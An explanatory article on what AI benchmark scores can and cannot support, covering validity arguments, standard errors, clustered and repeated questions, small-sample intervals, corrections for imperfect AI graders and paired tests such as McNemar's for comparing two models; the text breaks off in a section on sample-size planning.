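# What AI evaluation results can and cannot show: single scores, paired comparisons and task studies

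## What is being claimed when someone cites an evaluation result?

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a procedure that gives an AI system fixed inputs and scores what it does with them. Developers run evaluations to track progress, companies run them to choose a product, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for some models. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) define evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. People who look up a score are almost always deciding whether to buy, restrict or release a model, and they treat the score as evidence for something beyond the test itself.

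The main tool is the benchmark, a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule. Its modern form dates to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. For years DARPA had funded researchers who made grand promises about translation and computer vision, and it had trouble telling whether anyone had made progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), the agency replaced the promises with concrete problems, public training data and test data that competitors had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now cite benchmark scores to support claims about general capabilities, because benchmarks were introduced to move the field away from such claims.

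### How a benchmark score comes about

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 500 law questions. A gets 405 right and B gets 385, so A scores 81% and B scores 77%.

To produce the 81%, someone first writes or collects the questions, called items, and fixes a correct answer for each. The model is a trained network and cannot take a test by itself, so it needs a harness, the software around the model during the test. The harness words the prompt, supplies any tools, and limits the time and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It also contains the scorer, which compares each reply with the correct answer and returns a 1 or a 0. In some evaluations there is no single correct answer, so a person or another AI model grades the reply against a rubric. The last step is to average the scores.

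Freiesleben and Zezulka write this average as an error rate. For a model f and n items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the scoring rule, here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Model A made 95 mistakes in 500, so its empirical error is 0.19. What people usually want to know is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

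which is the average over everything that the source of the questions could produce, with the 500 items as a sample from it. Nobody observes the expected error. One can only infer it from the empirical error, and the inference needs assumptions about how the items came to be in the test.

### Seven claims in one sentence

People use the sentence "the model scored 81%" to make at least seven different claims:

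1. This set-up (this model, in this harness, with this scorer) got 405 of these 500 items right.
2. It would do about as well on more items of the same kind.
3. It does better than another model, such as B, on items of that kind.
4. It has a named ability, such as legal reasoning. After a low score, the claim is that it lacks the ability.
5. It can do a kind of real work, such as drafting a lease that a solicitor would accept.
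6. People who use it achieve more, or do more harm, than people who do not.
7. It is safe to deploy in a stated setting, such as a public advice line for tenants.

We devised the list and its order for this reference rather than taking them from a published standard. Roughly speaking, claims further down the list need more evidence, and the 500 answers supply less of it. Claim 1 needs only an honest record of the run. Claim 7 depends on who the tenants are, what they do with a wrong answer and what safeguards the operator has in place, and exam questions provide no information about these.

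It would be a mistake to read the list as a ladder on which one has to climb every rung. A law firm could give half of its junior staff access to model A, chosen by lot, and compare their work with that of the other half. The result would bear directly on claim 6, and nobody would need a benchmark score to interpret it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) has a similar pair of cases, a developer's score on questions with the text supplied and a firm's own study of memos that its staff reviewed. Both can be sound and still run in parallel, and the firm's study may simply replace the inference from the benchmark. (The paper's main concern is how separate claims join into one argument, which is a matter for the discussion of deployment decisions.)

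People probably jump most easily from the first two claims to the fourth. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives an example close to the one here, in which someone sees that a model passed 430 of 500 questions and concludes that it "has strong reasoning ability". The chapter distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that are easy to confuse. One is from the sample to more items of the same kind, and the other is from the items to a construct, the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. Adding items helps with the first but not the second. If legal exam questions are a poor guide to legal reasoning, a test with 50,000 of them will measure performance on such questions very precisely but will still be a poor guide to legal reasoning.

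*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that scores 82% has not been shown to have 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how to convert one figure into the other. The paper argues that evaluators should report when the conversion has not been assessed, and that a critic who then calls it nearly worthless is also making an unsupported estimate. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that benchmark results are inferences, although they look like direct measurements, and that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already relies on some theory of what capability is. They also found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

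The term "capability evaluation" adds to the confusion. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use it when asking whether a system is safe to deploy (claim 7), while companies that might adopt the system use it when asking whether the system can automate a particular task (claim 5). Two people can therefore cite the same evaluation and agree on every number in it while arguing about different claims.

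### What "it" is, and what "can" means

The claims above lean on the words "it" and "can", and both are ambiguous.

"It" may refer to the model, which is the trained network, or to the system, which is the model together with its tools, safeguards, instructions and users. Suppose the tenants' advice line runs on model A, with a search tool over housing law, an instruction to stay on the subject and a filter that passes eviction cases to a human adviser. The 81% is A's score in the benchmark's harness. Tenants use the advice line, which may do better than that because it can look up the statute, or worse because tenants leave out facts that an exam question would include. Burden and colleagues make a related distinction between systems that work on their own, such as ChatGPT, and components built to go inside something else.

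The word "can" brings in the distinction between capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do when someone makes it try, and propensity is what it tends to do. Suppose A can reply "I don't know" when the prompt offers that option, but almost always guesses when the prompt does not. It has the capability to admit ignorance but little propensity to do so. A test that scores only right and wrong answers would reveal neither. The distinction matters more in safety work, where evaluators look for both dangerous capabilities and a tendency to behave harmfully. Burden and colleagues group both under "evals". Evidence about one does not settle the other, because a model that could do something harmful may rarely do it unprompted, and a model that has never done it in testing may still be able to.

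### Validity belongs to the claim

Researchers in educational testing faced these problems long before machine learning researchers did. They traditionally divided a test's validity into separate types, concerning the test's content, how well it predicted some outcome, and the trait behind the scores. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single concept, in which validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. On this account, validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Messick added that scores depend on the items, the respondent and the context of the assessment, which for an AI model would include the harness.

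Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, as one of Messick's examples shows. A test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of difficult reading is unfair to poor readers as a measure of knowledge, because their scores come out too low. But if the same test is used to predict performance in a job that demands both the knowledge and the reading, the reading load is relevant and the same scores are good evidence.

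The working method comes from Kane (2013), *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. It is to write out the argument from the test responses to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption, and then judge whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, though Kane grants that they also tend to be more useful, which partly explains why people keep making them. Kane also separates interpretation from use. Evidence that validates an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation. For example, if the advice line rejects model A because tenants act on its wrong answers without checking, claim 7 has failed, but A may still answer about 81% of questions of that kind correctly.

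*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, divides the argument into four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as reflecting performance in the test setting, extrapolation treats it as reflecting performance in the real world, and implications cover what people then do with it. These correspond roughly to claims 1, 2, 5 and 7 in the list above.

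*Truth and evidence in validity theory*, a reply to Kane in the same journal issue, raises a serious objection to defining validity by evidence. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They measured it, and by the standards of the day they had strong evidence for their interpretation. Kane's definition would seem to make that interpretation valid, yet phlogiston does not exist. The objection bears on claim 4 in particular, because "reasoning" might be a bundle of unrelated skills rather than a single ability. Stanford AIMS Lab uses a stricter definition, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Scores alone can't reveal that causal structure, so the lab still relies on accumulating evidence, as Messick and Kane recommend. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary,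 one about what validity is and the other about how to find out. The evidence-based view is the usable one for deciding how much to believe about a score, but a well-supported interpretation can still be false.

### The same method applied to machine learning

Freiesleben and Zezulka carry Kane's approach over to benchmarks with a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F imply a conclusion I only when combined with a set of assumptions A. One procedure for drawing such a conclusion has four steps: stating the intended inference, specifying the conditions that would make it valid, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. The steps usually need to be repeated.

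They break large inferences into smaller ones that recur across cases. The conditions they give are sufficient, but weaker conditions are sometimes enough. The last column below relates each inference to the seven claims.

| Inference | What it asserts | Conditions | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The error or rank on the test items is also the expected error or rank on the benchmark | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them | 2 and 3 |
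| Extrapolation | The same error or rank holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores are informative across metrics | Part of the way to 4 |
| Conceptualisation | An error or rank that holds across benchmarks holds for the task in general | The test problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it | 4 and 5 |
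| Predictability | The lowest error of a set of models is the best that any model could reach | The models are diverse and the data plentiful; the data include the relevant features | None (it concerns the task, not a model) |
| Decision | Given this performance, a certain decision rule is right for a certain purpose | The rule reflects the costs and benefits; it is fair across subgroups; it has no bad systemic effects | 7 |

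Claim 2 has to meet three conditions, while an inference from a benchmark score to a decision, through generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation, has to meet eleven. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of such an inference to a bridge with several spans, which can collapse if one span fails even when the others are intact. Claiming that a model has an ability such as legal reasoning also requires a theory that explains what the ability is and how it relates to others, and test data that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that anyone has such a theory for language models yet.

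Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015 reported error rates fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and the field took this as progress on image classification generally. But when researchers rebuilt the test set by imitating the original collection method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The benchmark also gives full marks if any of a model's five guesses is right, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. About a fifth of the images have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. The models did keep their order on the rebuilt test set and on several other datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about error rates in general and keep a claim about rankings, with the caveat that the gaps between models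 shrank when experts allowed several labels per image.

Their other case concerns low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, from survey data on about 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. The scores cannot show that they are, because the dataset was small for its nearly 13,000 features and had gaps. Later interviews found one child whose unexpectedly good grades owed much to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. The scores still support the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will be poor.

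*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using a scale of model capability derived from benchmark scores. The paper checks the scale against Kane's four inferences with preregistered tests. Extrapolation passed because capability on the scale rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.880) and tracked two outside criteria. Scoring, the first inference in the chain, failed because some benchmarks worked differently for models released before the benchmark was published than for models released afterward, which could have been trained on its questions. Dropping the six flagged benchmarks out of ten barely changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it halved the typical estimate of how steeply price rises with capability. A buyer who only wanted to know which model ranks higher could have used either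 version of the scale, but the two give different estimates of what a given gain in capability costs.

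## What does a single benchmark score establish?

Model A got 405 of the 500 law questions right, and anyone with the record of the run can check this. Claim 2, that A would do about as well on more questions of the same kind, is an inference. The statistics needed to support it are old and well understood, but evaluators often leave them out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) observes that the industry prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

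### What the questions are a sample of

A score of 81% could be an estimate of either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

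A company whose customers only ask the same 500 questions would want benchmark accuracy. The choice of questions adds no error for that company, and the only uncertainty is whether A would answer them the same way if asked again. Almost everyone else wants generalized accuracy, the subject of claim 2.

Miller generalizes from the 500 questions to the larger set by assuming that they were drawn at random from an unseen and effectively infinite population of questions. How plausible this is depends on how the benchmark was made. If an examiner picked the questions at random from a bank of 20,000 past exam questions, the assumption is nearly true, and the result holds for that bank. More often, a team writes the questions or gathers them online, then removes those that reviewers dislike and perhaps also those that were easy for earlier models. The population is then whatever questions the team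 would have produced if it had continued in the same way. That may be good enough for predicting A's score on next year's edition of the test, but questions from real tenants don't come from that population.

It is hard to collect new test questions in the same way as the original ones. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set than on the original, and the drop was much too big to be sampling error. The assumption that the questions are independent of the model also fails if the model was trained on them.

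### The standard error

If the random draw is a fair description, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For A this is √(0.81 × 0.19/500) = 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 77.6% to 84.4%. The "95%" describes the method. If many evaluators each drew 500 questions and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain A's accuracy on the whole population.

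Since n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions. With 2,000 questions, A's interval would still be more than three points wide.

For scores between 0 and 1, such as partial credit, the sample variance of the scores replaces p(1 − p). Miller points out that the Llama 3 technical report used p(1 − p) for these scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

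### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 500 law questions are really 100 case descriptions with five questions about each. A model that misreads a case will tend to get several of its questions wrong, so the five answers carry less information than five answers about five cases. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 3. The variance triples, so the standard error grows by √3, from 1.75 to about 3.0 points, and the interval becomes roughly 75% to 87%. The 500 questions are worth about 167 independent ones.

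When the results are already in, an evaluator can calculate the correction from them. For every pair of questions in the same group, Miller's formula multiplies the two scores' distances from the average, and it adds these products to the variance. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. He applied it to Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

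| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |

DROP groups its 9,622 questions by passage, and they measure a model's score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage but loses very little precision, so a test's layout isn't enough to predict the size of the correction.

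Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the actual spread of scores. The main test ran a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school-maths template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score in only 51% of draws. The textbook formula correctly predicted that the spread would grow, but underpredicted the growth by 13% to 21% because it doesn't account for drawing templates without replacement from a limited pool. With that correction, it predicted a spread 3.49 times as large, against 3.52 measured.

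Estimating the correction from the results themselves requires a fair number of groups. Qiu tried resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's formula, which raised coverage on ten templates to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, coverage was only 53% for 40 tasks from two code repositories. It was zero for 40 tasks from one repository, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Taking ρ from earlier results on the same kind of test gave coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated draws.

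All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, an average of 42 tasks each. Qiu found that repositories account for only about 3.4% of the variance in a typical system's results. With so many tasks per repository, even that small correlation gives a design effect of about 2.4 by the formula above. For a claim about software in general, rather than these 12 projects, the standard error should be at least one and a half times the usual figure.

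### What repeated runs can reduce

Many models give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Part of the chance error in a score therefore comes from which questions are in the test, and part from which answers the model happened to give. Miller separates the two:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

Here x is the model's chance of getting a question right, which varies by question, σ² is the variance of its answers to one question, and K is the number of times the evaluator asks each question. Increasing K shrinks only the second term.

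For model A, assume that a third of the total variance is answer noise. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy (these 500 questions) | Generalized accuracy (questions like them) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.43 |

An evaluator learns a lot about these 500 questions from ten runs, but not much more about other questions than from one run. Ten runs produce 5,000 answers, but putting n = 5,000 into the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.55 points, when the true figure for claim 2 is 1.47. The correct method is to average the ten answers to each question first and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

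The benefit of repeated runs depends heavily on answer noise's share of the variance, which was assumed to be a third. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, and answer noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The share also differs between tests with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes a task with word problems about small tables and another that asks whether logical arguments are valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more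 from extra runs on the logic task and more from extra questions on the table task.

Keller and colleagues estimate these components with a generalized linear mixed model, which assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each AI model. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST also notes that the ordinary formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

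The opposite mistake is probably more harmful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several benchmarks whose published intervals come from reruns alone, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. These intervals belong in the middle column of the table above, but readers mistake them for the kind in the right-hand column. OpenAI resamples attempts in the same way in its system cards and concedes that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which has 89 tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

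Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Miller advises against setting it to zero to get rid of answer noise, because this moves the noise into the differences between questions, where reruns can't reduce it. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that would get it right 40% of the time always fails. In Miller's example, the variance left after unlimited reruns triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases, the average score shifts as well.

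### Small tests and near-perfect scores

Suppose A takes a short test on eviction law and gets all 30 questions right. The formula gives √(1 × 0/30) = 0, so the interval is from 100% to 100%, as if 30 questions had proved that A never makes a mistake. With 29 right the interval runs from 90% to 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the chance error in an average as bell-shaped when the sample is large.)

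The trouble starts from using the observed score to work out the error. Wilson's method, from 1927, asks instead which true accuracies are compatible with the result, and calculates the standard error separately for each candidate. For 30 out of 30, the lowest compatible accuracy p is the one that lies exactly 1.96 of its own standard errors below 100%:

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30)

The solution is p = 30/(30 + 1.96²) = 0.886, so the interval runs from about 89% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives 88.8% to 99.9%, which is nearly the same.

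Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also fell short on small tests with grouped questions. The researchers recommend Wilson's or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they warn that a large benchmark often consists of small ones. LiveBench, for instance, averaged 55 questions per task at the time.

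Miller's advice conflicts with this less than it seems to. He recommends the central limit theorem throughout, regards resampling methods as mostly unnecessary, and includes HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, among his illustrations, but he also says that the theorem needs a large number of questions. For a score of 137 out of 164, switching to Wilson's method moves each end of the interval by less than one point. For A's 405 out of 500, the switch changes the interval from 77.6% to 84.4% into 77.3% to 84.2%. The choice matters for tests with a few dozen items and for scores near 0% or 100%. Wilson's method takes no more work, so there is little reason not to use it for all right-or-wrong items. The same arithmetic applies when a safety test finds no failures.

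### Settings that the interval leaves out

The analysis so far assumes that the run worked properly. The formula uses all 500 zeros and ones as recorded, so a reply that the software cut off halfway counts as a zero, just as a wrong answer does.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, describes what can differ between two runs of the same test. One experiment used gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Different prompts and temperatures gave average scores from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant on so few questions, and that one unchanged set-up varied about as much, so the range is not proof that wording changes the result. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder's news report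 on the same analysis, gives the range and attributes it to the configuration without this caveat.

The harness's effect on AI agents' scores is much harder to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness (Epoch AI calls it the scaffold) moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. A 500-task test has a standard error of about two points, so gaps of this size would be very unlikely if the harness made no difference.

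Epoch AI found even larger differences between the companies that host open models. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others returned empty replies or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so much of the gap probably reflects bad service. The low scores may still matter to a buyer who plans to use one of those hosts.

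Developers also change their own methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs when it reported GPQA. This changes the noise in the score but not its expected value. OpenAI changed the number of attempts in a majority vote on AIME, a maths competition, from 64 to 8 between its o1 and o3 models. This is more serious, because a majority vote among 64 attempts can have a different expected score from a vote among 8.

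### Graders that make mistakes

If the law questions need written answers, the scorer will often be another AI model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Suppose human lawyers check the grader and find that it fails 10% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. It awards A 81%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true accuracy θ with a formula that epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests:

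θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the observed score, q₁ is the share of right answers that the grader passes (0.90) and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails (0.95). This gives 0.76/0.85, or about 89%. As a check, 447 right answers out of 500 would lead to about 402 correct passes, the 53 wrong answers would add about 3 mistaken ones, and the total is 405.

The ordinary interval, 77.6% to 84.4%, does not even contain 89%. More questions would make this worse, because the interval would tighten around 81%.

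This grader understates any accuracy above one third and overstates any below it, so a model that is right 10% of the time would score 13.5%. This narrows the measured gap between good and bad models.

The correction adds uncertainty because the two error rates are themselves estimates. If the lawyers checked 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.8 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The interval is then about 82% to 97%, and roughly 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the grader marks right answers wrong. Past a certain point, paying lawyers to check more of the grader's verdicts is better than adding exam questions.

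The error rates also have to be right for the model under test. If the grader marks 15% of A's right answers as wrong, perhaps because A writes in a style that the lawyers' sample did not include, the true accuracy is 95%. If it marks only 5% of them as wrong, the true accuracy is 84%. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under a shift between the checked sample and the test, but that can only hold if the grader's two error rates are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when they differ. The correction divides the resulting error by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.85 here and close to zero for a grader that barely beats guessing, so with a weak grader the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one.

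Messing examines a related problem, that a score depends on which judge gives it. In a safety test with 141 prompt-and-response pairs and three AI judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. In the safety test and in a second application, on political ideology, Messing's corrected standard errors were about 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual ones. The error that the usual ones leave out does not shrink as the test grows. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the right value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

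Messing's corrected interval allows for judges that the evaluator did not use, so it is too wide for someone who cares only about one fixed panel's verdict. The figures also depend heavily on the kind of test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%, which fits Epoch AI's result on GPQA Diamond. Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to reply with a letter. Without that instruction, many replies ran on until the software cut them off, and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

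Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports what seems to be the reverse of Messing's finding on safety. Most of the noise came from the tested model's own variability, and adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. But Kaplan uses the same judge to compare a model before and after a change, so if the judge is too lenient both times, the leniency cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in a single score, for which Messing recommends averaging over several judges. In the safety test, using three judges with three prompts each was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

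## When two models score differently, is one better?

Model A scored 81% on the law exam and model B scored 77%. The two percentages alone cannot settle claim 3, that A would also beat B on other questions of the same kind. The full exam record often can, because it shows which questions each model got right.

### Why the two accuracies are not enough

For each question, subtract B's score from A's. The result is 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. The average of these 500 numbers is the gap of 4.0 points. How far chance could have moved the gap depends on their variance, which is

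Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If A and B had answered different questions, it would be zero and we could add the two variances, which are 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154 for A and 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177 for B. The gap would then have a standard error of √(0.331/500), or 2.6 points, and its 95% interval would run from −1.0 to +9.0 points, so A might be slightly worse than B.

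But A and B answered the same questions, so A can't have scored higher because it was given an easier set. Easy questions raise both scores, and that effect cancels out in the difference. The covariance term in the formula accounts for this cancellation. It is normally positive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

When every answer is right or wrong, the variance depends on just two counts. Let b be the number of questions that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Then

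Var(A − B) = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

Statisticians call these b + c questions discordant. The published accuracies fix b − c at 20 but leave b + c open. Here are two exam records that both give 81% and 77%:

| | 45–25 split | 70–50 split |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 360 | 335 |
| Only A right | 45 | 70 |
| Only B right | 25 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 45 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
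| 95% interval for the gap | +0.7 to +7.3 | −0.3 to +8.3 |

With the 45–25 split, A's lead is larger than chance would easily explain, but with the 70–50 split it isn't quite. At one extreme, B never gets a question right that A missed, so the split is 20–0 and the interval is +2.3 to +5.7. At the other, the two models never fail the same question, so the split is 115–95 and the interval is −1.7 to +9.7. This is wider than the interval for separate exams because the covariance between the models' scores is negative.

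### McNemar's test and the overlap habit

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. If the two models are equally good, each discordant question is like a coin toss between them, so A should win about half. The statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 45–25 split gives 400/70 = 5.7 and the 70–50 split gives 400/120 = 3.3, in line with the two intervals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same coin-toss argument under the name of the sign test. Wang shows that it agrees closely with the paired interval and with the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times.

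When there are few discordant questions (those only one model got right), it is better to calculate the exact probability of the result, treating each one as a coin toss. If the models are equally skilled, the chance that one model or the other wins all of them is 3.1% with six discordant questions and 6.3% with five. So if two models differ on fewer than six questions, neither can have a significant lead at the 5% level, no matter how many questions they both got right.

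Two models' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. A's interval runs from 77.6% to 84.4% and B's from 73.3% to 80.7%. Many readers check for overlap and would call this a tie, which is wrong for the 45–25 split. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, or 7.1 points here. A correct test on separate exams requires a gap of 5.0 points, and the paired test with the 45–25 split requires 3.3.

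If two models' intervals don't overlap, this indicates a difference between them, provided the intervals include every source of error that matters for the claim. This is because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. Overlap indicates very little. When Messing widened the intervals on Terminal-Bench 2.0 until all 16 neighbouring pairs overlapped, four leads no longer appeared proven, but this did not show that any two models were equally good.

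### Two wins out of three

Miller illustrates the paired method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks:

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

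Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, and by wider margins than it loses the third, but the only significant difference is Galleon's lead on MATH. HumanEval has too few questions for a three-point gap to be significant. MGSM's many questions are translations of only 250 problems. If Miller had ignored this grouping, the standard error would have been about 1.0 points rather than 1.7, and Dreadnought's lead there would have looked significant.

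Miller suggests that a careful analyst would conclude that Galleon is the better model, although Dreadnought looks better at first. That goes a little too far if it means that Galleon is better overall. The results support a lead for Galleon on problems like those in MATH but leave the other two tests undecided, with the estimates still favouring Dreadnought. Wang describes pooling such results by dividing each difference by its standard error and combining the quotients with weights. With equal weights, the pooled value is 0.3, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. Weighting by the number of questions raises it to about 1.8, still in Galleon's favour. A buyer who wants a single winner therefore has to decide how much coding matters relative to maths, which isn't a statistical question.

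### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is capable of detecting the difference of interest. The probability that it does so is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the true gap the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. As before, σ² is answer noise and K is the number of runs per question.

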